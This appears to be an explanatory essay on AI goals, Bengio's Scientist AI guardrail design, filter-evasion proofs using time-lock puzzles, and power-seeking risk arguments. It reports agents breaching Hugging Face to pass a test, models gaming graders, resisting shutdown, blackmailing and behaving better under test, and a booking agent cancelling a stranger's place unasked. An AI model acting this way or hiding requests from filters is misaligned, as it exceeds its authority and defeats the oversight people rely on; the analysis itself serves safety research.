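The contradiction exists only if intelligence includes this kind of reflection, and on Bostrom's definition it doesn't. Archer and Suhendra's account fits the models' sensitivity to how a story begins, and they accept that such systems are risky. The account is a poorer fit for the agents that refused. Those agents did step back, and the agent that paused before the "GO" message had also recognised the problem. Archer and Suhendra could say that these agents were extending a different plot, about a conscientious employee. But if every possible action extends some plot, nobody can use the theory to predict which action an agent will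 take.

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio makes a different complaint in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (2026). Using Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance, he says the AI industry treats the intentional stance as the only explanation worth pursuing. This suits the industry, because people who believe the model decided to attack Hugging Face may not ask who gave it impossible tasks and switched off the safeguards.

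Salvaggio often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, as long as we then ask where the "trying" came from. He also thinks text can have meaning without a mind behind it, since text that runs a program has effects whether or not anybody meant it.

Others defend the word "want" by giving it a modest meaning. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses it for "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" and, like Soares, sets feelings aside. Gowers considers it practically certain that AI systems have wants of this kind, and he cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence. Cheung adds that people can check claims about such wants, because they are claims about behaviour.

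By that standard, the word "want" is useful in some cases and misleading in others. Somebody who knew that the agents wanted to pass ExploitGym, and what they believed about the scorer, could have predicted that they would keep going after they had the flag. This would have been hard to predict from the design stance alone, because OpenAI hadn't designed the scorer to work as the agents imagined. But somebody who concluded from a model's choices that it wanted to save lives would have wrongly predicted better essays when lives were at stake. Salvaggio's question about design is still needed to explain why the agents wanted so badly to pass, and to find out what would have prevented the breach.

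### Telling a borrowed goal from a lasting one

A goal is borrowed if the model has it only because of something in its current input, such as an instruction, a role or another agent's message. A lasting goal is in the weights and carries over to new situations. Both can produce the same behaviour in a single run, so telling them apart requires changing something and running the model again.

| What the researcher changes | If the goal is borrowed | If the goal is lasting |
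|---|---|---|
| Removes the goal from the instructions and notes | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues, at least in some situations |
| Gives the model an unrelated job | The goal disappears | The goal reappears when the job offers a way to achieve it |
| Offers the outcome as a reward for other work | No effect on the work | The model does better work |
| Changes the model's belief about how to achieve the goal | Behaviour changes only where the input supplies the goal | Behaviour changes across many tasks |
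| Suppresses the matching pattern of activity inside the network | Behaviour changes only where the input supplies the goal | Behaviour changes across many tasks |

None of these tests is enough by itself. A borrowed goal can survive a change of instructions if a copy remains in the agent's notes. A lasting goal may not show in a model's behavior when the instructions discourage it. ChatGPT's normal instructions made attacks far rarer, but we can't tell from that whether they removed the tendency to satisfy the grader or only one way of acting on it. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 did, so researchers need a way to check what situation the model thinks it is in.

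The preferences Mazeika and colleagues measured fail the reward test, at least in the models Zhou and Ackerman tried. The resistance to shutdown seems to come mostly from the instruction to finish the maths problems. The blackmail is harder to classify. Some of it continued after the researchers removed the conflict over the goal, but the scenario still included the invented company and its emails.

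Satisfying the grader is the best candidate for a lasting goal. On many coding tasks, o3's behavior changed with its beliefs about the grader, although no instruction mentioned it. In the breach, the same goal kept agents working for days on a problem that didn't exist. But both cases involved scored tasks, and a lasting goal should also show up elsewhere. One could give the research model behind the breach an ordinary unscored task, such as planning a family's holiday, and see whether it still looked for a grader. Outsiders can't run this test at present. OpenAI has quarantined the model's weights, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't ask it any questions.

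## Attempts to build reasoning systems without agency

The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably learned to aim to pass because their training rewarded results. Some researchers want to avoid this problem by building a reasoner whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The hope that a very intelligent machine could be just a tool predates ChatGPT, as does the main argument against it.

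### Tools, services and the pull towards agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). An agent and a tool can both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but the agent then carries it out, while the tool only shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it computes a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that a far more intelligent AI could work in the same way.

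The engineer Eric Drexler proposed something similar on a larger scale in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured many separate AI services instead of one general agent, with each service doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but its job ends once it has produced the translation. Some services could develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without a single agent in charge.

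The writer Gwern Branwen had already replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that users and competition favour agents. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper than its rivals. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations to do should learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

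Gwern was largely right about the market. Products such as OpenAI's Dots now look for work on their own, and much of the progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. But a tool doesn't have to beat agents at everything to be worth building. It might be good enough to check what they do, and checking agents is now the main short-term purpose of the most ambitious project of this kind.

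### Three pillars of agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop a proposed system he calls Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropists provided the first $40 million. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars more.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as the three pillars of agency, each of which comes in degrees. Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal, and intelligence means the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

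Their example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, a condition that causes almost total paralysis. They say such a person can't affect the world, however intelligent they are. But it is hard to remove every affordance. Many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking. An AI that only answers questions can likewise affect the world through anyone who reads the answers.

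Scientist AI would have few ways to act on the world, but its safety depends mainly on removing goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues consider a system goal-directed if it has an arbitrary preference. A program that learns to give accurate probabilities that a photo shows a cat or a dog has no such preference. It would have a very minimal one if its developers decided to give cats twice as much weight as dogs. By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed, though post-training usually makes it so.

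Bengio and colleagues think that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. Hume thought that reason alone moves nobody to act, and LawZero is in effect trying to build a machine based on that idea.

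Earlier proposals for question-answering AIs, often called oracles, mostly involved confining a superintelligence after it was built. LawZero hopes to train a system that doesn't develop preferences, which would reduce the need for confinement.

### How the Predictor would learn

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The design's core is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and outputs the probability that the statement is true.

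An ordinary language model learns to predict what people would write next, including lies, flattery and threats. The Predictor's training data would therefore go through contextualisation, which turns every source into true statements. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's claim that its product is safe becomes a record that the company said so on a particular date. Even "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said it. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go into the data as facts.

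If training stopped there, the Predictor might learn only who says what. So for every record that somebody claimed x, the system must also consider "x is true" as a possible explanation of the claim. If a compound lowers blood pressure, that fact helps explain papers from dozens of laboratories, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations that account for many claims at once. A user could then ask whether the compound works and get an answer to that question, instead of a prediction of what a doctor would say.

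The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that remains after taking all the evidence into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context and Dₙ is the set of n records. P₀ is the prior, which gives theories with shorter descriptions a higher starting probability, as Solomonoff's method does. Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a rich set of theories, so the Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), is an approximation.

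The Predictor can learn from a statement without assuming that it is true. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a company's product is safe. The company says the product is safe, which it would do with probability 0.95 if this were true and 0.8 if it weren't, so the probability rises only to about 54%. An independent laboratory then reports the same thing, which it would do with probability 0.9 if the product were safe and 0.1 if it weren't, so the probability rises to about 91%.

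This approach should also make the Predictor cautious. If two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives an action no chance of causing harm while the other gives it a 40% chance, the posterior averages them to a 20% chance. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the first would have no good reason for its confidence that the action is safe.

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor rates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several explanations. This resembles a chain of thought, except that every step has a probability that people can check.

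### Training that ignores consequences

The most unusual requirement is that training must never favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It rules out reinforcement learning on results in the world and less obvious kinds of feedback, such as releasing several versions and keeping the most accurate. A version could do well in that comparison by making the world easier to predict. Developers may record what happened after a release and use it as evidence in a later training run, but each run uses a fixed dataset.

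The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. A weather forecaster can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches without issuing the warning for that reason.

Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry. Let J be the training score and σ an operation that swaps futures that are equally likely given the past. Then J(Q) must equal J(σQ). Otherwise, training would favor one equally likely future over another.

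They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the published forecasts influence which way it goes. A forecaster who wanted the number to reach 10 could skew the forecasts upwards when it was below 10 and downwards when it was above. A predictor with the right symmetry can't do this, because any pull towards 10 would come with a matching pull towards −10. It could still pull the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden preferences but not all, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

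### Withholding risky answers

Before an answer goes out, ordinary software asks the Predictor how the answer would affect the probability of some harmful event H, which people have defined in advance. It calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold the answer),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would have a Δ of about 0.70, compared with 0.04 for one that raised it from 50% to 51%. The guardrail is therefore most sensitive to answers that multiply a small risk.

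The same method could check an agent's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding software would then allow the patch, block it or ask a person.

The guardrail blocks some answers because of their effects, so it encodes a preference about consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the preference is in code that people wrote and can inspect. But somebody has to define H, and they say that a definition that could withstand a powerful system trying to get round it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They hope that an imperfect definition will be enough when the Predictor isn't trying to get round it.

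### The safety bound

Even with the right training objective, the finished Predictor will differ somewhat from the ideal posterior. The worry is that its errors might form a dangerous pattern. For example, the network might contain something like a hidden agent that underestimates harm whenever this helps a plan to get past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

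νₜ(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| νₜ | The probability distribution over the Predictors that training could have produced at step t, given its random elements |
| Dangerous | Using the Predictor behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer |
| Loss band | A group of Predictors with about the same training loss |
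| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training |
| C_bad | The most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band |

If, in every band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training can multiply this share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This limit holds overall because it holds within each band, and the overall probability is a weighted average over the bands. The theorem doesn't show that C_bad and R_shell are small, which is the hard part.

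Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky messages. For that harm to occur, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

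That number depends almost entirely on errors being independent across messages, which Bengio and colleagues use only as an illustration and don't assume in the theorem. A neural network uses the same internal features to judge many messages. If it had failed to learn that a certain kind of flattery is manipulative, it might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors could be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the technical appendix that the estimate can fail if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that barely affect its training loss. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument, because correlated errors are common in machine learning.

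The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, and it is an advantage over reinforcement learning, where the reward can directly favour a strategy nobody wanted. But such accidents are hard to rule out. In practice, neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would show that R_shell is large, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small.

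A simpler argument does not rely on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so it will end up safe if the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The safety of the ideal posterior also has to be checked, because small risks can add up. For example, a guardrail that allows any answer with a Δ below 0.01 could release a thousand answers just under the limit. If their effects on the log-odds add together, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%.

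The theorem also has a narrow scope. It covers harm that comes from goals hidden in the Predictor, and it judges that harm by what the posterior can foresee. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, an honest Predictor may help somebody to make it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse
- malicious queries, and a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged
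- agents that people build on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors that interact.

They also don't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is finding out what a network has learned when its answers may not reflect it. The Explainer should expose anything the system can put into words, but some of what a network represents may be impossible to express that way.

### What LawZero has built so far

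The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for this step, on which every later step depends. As an early implementation of part of the approach, Bengio and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tristan Deleu and others, who trained networks to sample possible causal explanations of a dataset in proportion to their probability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried such methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to generate.

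The complete system still seems some way off. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) said it would use computing power donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. In November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as under construction.

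In the short term, the 2025 paper proposes to make an early guardrail, probably the first product, by fine-tuning an existing leading model. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, and has probably been through reinforcement learning too. The safety argument is for a Predictor trained from scratch on contextualised data, so it doesn't cover a fine-tuned model. The guardrail might still work well, but LawZero would have to show this by testing it.

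### A loop around the Predictor

It is easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A program could query Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. In decision theory terms, the program would add utilities to the Predictor's probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility. They reply that the goal would then be in the surrounding software, where people can read it, and that the Predictor could check each action. If Ana's flight agent worked like this, nothing in the Predictor would favour getting her to Vienna. If the agent were instead trained on results, its developers would also have to worry about goals in its weights.

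This is a good reply to the objection that separating the two achieves nothing, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent would be safe. The 2025 paper concedes that asking the system for plans could bring back dangerous intermediate goals, even though nobody trained it on a reward. A plan to keep a website running for a year might well include preventing anyone from switching off the server, because that makes the plan more likely to succeed. The guardrail would have to catch that step, and someone with bad intentions could leave the guardrail out.

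### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose savers will panic if a trusted system predicts their bank is likely to fail. If the system publishes a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a system that chooses forecasts only for their accuracy will not favor the harmless one.

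Bengio and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point, because the published probability q satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

The word "do" means that the Predictor treats publication as an action somebody takes from outside and works out what would follow. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.9 both satisfy the equation. The surrounding software would choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm. The 2025 paper suggests instead asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or influenced nobody. That avoids the choice, but the forecast may then be wrong when people do read it.

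Neither solution makes forecasts neutral, because whoever writes the rule for choosing between 5% and 90% has some power over whether the bank survives. A written rule is still better than leaving the choice to chance or to a preference hidden in a network, since a regulator could read the rule and object to it.

The more serious danger is a system that learns to make its forecasts come true. Consequence-invariant training should prevent this, because the Predictor wouldn't get a better training score if a bank failed after the Predictor had forecast its failure. A forecaster trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts would lack this protection.

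### Experiments, tools and competition

A scientific AI needs experiments, databases and other tools to be useful. Gwern's argument suggests that a system able to use these to seek out information for itself will outperform one that can't.

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can seek information even if the Predictor has no goals. People or ordinary software can run a search or an experiment and give the Predictor the result. They can also use the Predictor's probabilities to choose which experiment to run. For example, if two theories about a drug predict very different effects on the liver, a liver function test will help more in deciding between them than a test for which both predict the same result.

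They allow tool use only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate and the tool's output enters only as evidence. New documents must be contextualised first. If part of the system learns which tools to use, its training must reward better predictions, not effects in the world. Training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

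These conditions seem coherent, but they exclude reinforcement learning on real-world results, which is behind much recent progress. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI might keep up anyway. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, and AlphaGo's successors became superhuman by training on games they generated from those rules. If Scientist AI could learn compact theories of the world, it could similarly generate its own practice questions and would need less real data. But people already knew the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues admit that this approach has generally been less successful where a system has to learn the rules first.

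They also agree with Gwern that competition between companies and countries favours agents, and they think only global coordination can overcome that pressure. They hope governments will agree on limits more easily if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits. So even if the design works, its wider success depends partly on whether governments act.

### Filters weaker than the model they check

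*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) raises a technical objection to the guardrail by proving that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. To make one, somebody multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get N. The solution is the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by N. Anyone who knows p and q can shrink the exponent and find the solution quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each squaring uses the result of the one before.

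A malicious user can hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't block the prompt without also blocking harmless ones. If the user and the model share a secret key, under standard assumptions no filter with a practical running time can detect the request, even a filter more powerful than the model.

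A related theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. Ball and colleagues show that there can be harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, and they apply this to Scientist AI. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent it checks, some harmful prompts will get through. Bengio and colleagues had already said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent. Ball and colleagues ask why, in that case, anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

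One answer is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, even if it took hours to solve, and a guardrail might detect that a plan involves switching off a monitoring system without being able to produce a better plan. The theorem about answers shows that checking isn't always easy, but not how often it is hard. Ball and colleagues also accept that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but reply that security flaws that once looked contrived have later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016.

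The result is a strong reason not to rely on a fast filter that uses little compute as the only defence, but it is much weaker evidence against reasoning without agency. In this argument, judgement means being able to tell which outputs are harmful, and a system could do that without wanting anything. Ball and colleagues also suggest that the theorem about answers implies a need for agency, because sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is to carry it out. Somebody may therefore have to run an experiment, but it doesn't have to be the reasoner, and the reasoner doesn't have to care about the result.

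### Microsoft's alternative

Other developers want to keep agents but change what the agents prioritize. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

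An agent that followed this code wouldn't have attacked another company to pass an impossible test. The approach also suits the market better than LawZero's, because customers keep their agents. Developers can test it fairly directly by giving a model tasks it can't complete honestly and counting how often it gives up.

Microsoft's approach is weak because it relies on the agent's own dispositions. Microsoft would have to train its models to follow the code, and a model that has learned to seek its grader's approval, as the later version of o3 had, might follow the code only when it predicts that approval. LawZero's approach avoids this problem if its training works as intended, but it is much further from a finished product.

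Lu and Bengio describe an incident that shows what each approach would need. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the first person on the list. The man hadn't told it to do this. He asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

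A Scientist AI guardrail could have blocked the cancellation if somebody had thought to count losing a place in a gym class as a harm. An agent that followed Microsoft's code should have told the man he would have to wait, but it would have needed to recognise that cancelling a stranger's booking was against the rules even though the gym's software allowed it.

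## Whether risk judgements should rest on capability or on agency

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking had the ability to do it (capability), a tendency to get round obstacles (propensity), and access to a booking system that didn't check who was cancelling (affordance). If any one of these had been missing, the stranger would have kept the place. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about which of the three to worry about first, and the answer depends partly on how the harm comes about.

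### Three paths to harm

An AI system can cause harm through misuse, through error, or by pursuing something that nobody asked for.

In misuse, a person intends the harm. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a thousand convincing fake bank letters supplies the goal himself. The chatbot must be able to write the letters and tend to comply, but it doesn't need tools, because the fraudster can post the letters.

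A system can cause harm simply by making an error. If a model misplaces a decimal point and a nurse relies on the answer, a patient may get ten times the right dose. Ana's flight agent also made an error when it bought a second ticket because its notes were out of date.

On the third path, the system competently does something its users and developers didn't want. It may pursue an outcome nobody chose or, like the gym agent, use an unauthorised means to an outcome somebody did want. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) compares this to an employee stealing from the company, and an error to an employee giving a bad presentation. The difference is whether the problem lies in the system's objectives or its competence, though he admits the two aren't always easy to tell apart.

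| Path | Capability | Propensity | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Enough to help with the harmful task | Only a tendency to comply | Access for the malicious person, who can often do the rest |
| Error | Enough for people to rely on it, but too little for the task | Perhaps a tendency to guess or to sound certain | Somebody who acts on the answer, or a tool that does |
| Unasked pursuit | Enough to get past obstacles and safeguards | A tendency to pursue the outcome or use the unauthorised means | A way to act, such as tools, accounts or people it can persuade |

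A system that wants nothing is therefore not necessarily safe. Other people can misuse it for their own ends, and it can cause harm by mistake without anyone wanting it to. Even on the third path, the system's goal can come from a user, as the gym agent's did.

Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, makes a similar point about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in early 2026. Agents posted manifestos and the creeds of a "Church of Molt". The press asked whether AI had become conscious, while security researchers warned that the agents might leak their users' personal information. Bariach observes that a more capable agent could attack its critics without believing in the Church of Molt, just by acting consistently with patterns in its training.

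The absence of wants is still reassuring, because a system with no goals at all, whether its own or borrowed, has no reason to hide its mistakes or resist correction.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose people use an AI system in a million sessions, and that 100 of those sessions are malicious. The safeguards let 5% of the malicious sessions through, which is 5 sessions, and 20% of these succeed. The result is 1 serious harm. The developer then turns the system into an agent with tools. It now takes a harmful action that nobody asked for in 1 session per 100,000, which is 10 sessions, and 30% of these actions succeed. That adds 3 serious harms:

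expected harms = (100 × 0.05 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.30) = 1 + 3 = 4.

All these numbers are invented, including the 90% in the last row below, but they show how the choice of remedy works.

| Change | Harms from misuse | Harms from unasked action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Halve both success rates by making the system less capable | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Remove unasked action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
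| Add an approval step that stops 90% of unasked actions | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Removing unasked action reduces harm more here only because unasked action causes more of the harm than misuse does. If 1,000 of the sessions were malicious, misuse would cause 10 harms and the total would be 13. Halving the success rates would then cut the total to 6.5, while removing unasked action would cut it only to 10. For the original system without tools, removing unasked action would not reduce harm at all.

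The example leaves out errors, which can make a less capable system more dangerous. Suppose errors cause an additional 2 serious harms per million sessions and the less capable version makes twice as many errors. Halving the success rates would still prevent 2 harms, but the extra errors would cause 2 new ones, so the total would stay at 6.

It also treats all harms as equal. One successful fraud may ruin a family, but an agent that copied itself to other computers and resisted removal could go on doing damage for months. Whether to expect this second kind of harm depends largely on instrumental convergence.

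### Why most goals make resources and survival useful

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals make some of the same intermediate goals useful, so Bostrom's sand-counting machine would have a reason to stay switched on. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Carlsmith lists five of these intermediate goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

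Keeping one's present goals is the least obvious of these. Ana can stop her agent's search by deleting a note. But if the agent were determined to get her to Vienna regardless of what she said later, it would have a reason to protect the note, because without it nothing would book the flight.

Carlsmith explains the general argument in terms of options. Suppose a system could end up in any of ten situations, only one of which is possible if somebody switches it off. If we know nothing about the system's goal, each situation is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. Staying on is then the better choice for nine goals out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved more general results of this kind.

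This argument counts possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. They might train a system to rank "stopped when told to" above everything else. A reason to seek power can also be weaker than the reasons against it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task, or 95% if it secretly takes more computing power and isn't caught. If its operators would notice 10% of the time and cancel the task, taking the power would lower its chance of finishing to about 86% (0.9 × 0.95), so it does better without the extra power. If they would notice only 2% of the time, taking the power would raise its chance to about 93%.

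For a system that plans, capability can change propensity. An agent could start to misbehave without any change in its goal, just because it got better at avoiding detection. How much the goal demands also matters, because an agent that only needs one plane ticket has little use for a data centre.

There is some experimental evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but the hiders learned to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to climb over walls. This shows that control of resources can emerge without a direct reward. It is weaker evidence about real-world power, since the game was very simple and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

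### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use such predictions when it planned.

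A system that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner in this sense only if it chooses what to write in order to promote its own objectives. But a planner doesn't need permanent goals. It may have an objective only once somebody gives it a task, and it may do nothing except answer questions.

The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

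| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
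| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and they are more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right. Someone who thinks developers will have little reason to build planners with strategic awareness might give the second premise 20%, which would lower the original 5% to about 1.3%.

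Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic awareness, and specialised systems might do much of the economy's work. But he expects planning and awareness to be useful for many tasks, and thinks training may produce them even if nobody aims for them. In 2021, he thought existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That is harder to say of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which worked on a plan for days and reasoned, though wrongly, about how their scorer would judge them.

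The argument also shows that being capable is not enough to make a system seek power. AlphaGo plays Go far better than most people and plans its moves, but it models only the board, so it can't represent the advantage of owning another computer. To seek power, a system also needs an objective that conflicts with what people want, and a situation in which seeking power serves that objective. Carlsmith imagines an electricity grid run by an AI whose flawed objective leads it to supply only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful, but the AI isn't seeking power unless it also does something like hacking into other computers or resisting its removal.

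In practice, capability is still some evidence of power-seeking, because developers tend to turn capable models into agents and train them by rewarding results. This link depends on how developers build AI, which they could change.

### What capability tests can catch

People who judge risk mainly by capability can start their argument with misuse. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent might do so without wanting anything, if somebody gets past its safeguards. A model without that ability won't help anyone make one, whatever its dispositions.

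Capability is also easier to measure, since a single success shows that a model can do something. Measuring propensity can take a very large number of tests. In the worked example, the agent took a harmful action nobody had asked for in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. A developer who tested it in 1,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of seeing this happen at least once. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 sessions without a single case, because (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 is about 0.05. Those sessions would also have to resemble real use, and any signs of testing would have to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

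A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one, though. GPT-4 did far better at the number game with a search program around it, so a tester who tried it without one would have badly underestimated what people could do with the model. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations aren't on track to do what people expect of them.

Capability tests will also become less informative as models improve. If every leading model can help with a cyberattack, a test for that ability no longer helps a hospital choose between them. The hospital needs to know which model is least likely to do something it wasn't asked to do.

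### Whether there is an adversary

The best reason to put agency first is that a system without goals doesn't work against anyone. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination with a capable agent that seeks power. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't act to spread itself or prevent the cleanup. The agent would try to do both, and might outmatch the people trying to contain it. Harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to limit, because the system won't try to keep its power when people intervene.

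An adversary also makes other safety measures less reliable. Unlike a bridge, an agent might behave better when it is being inspected. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore adds situational awareness to Carlsmith's conditions, meaning that a system recognises that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system with a goal and this awareness could behave well until its developers release it.

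Even if a system has no goals of its own, human adversaries can give it harmful ones. In April 2023, an anonymous user told Auto-GPT, an early agent built on GPT-4, to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted some menacing messages on Twitter, but it wasn't capable enough to carry out the instruction. Nobody had to train the goal into the model, and a much more capable model running the same agent would have been a serious problem.

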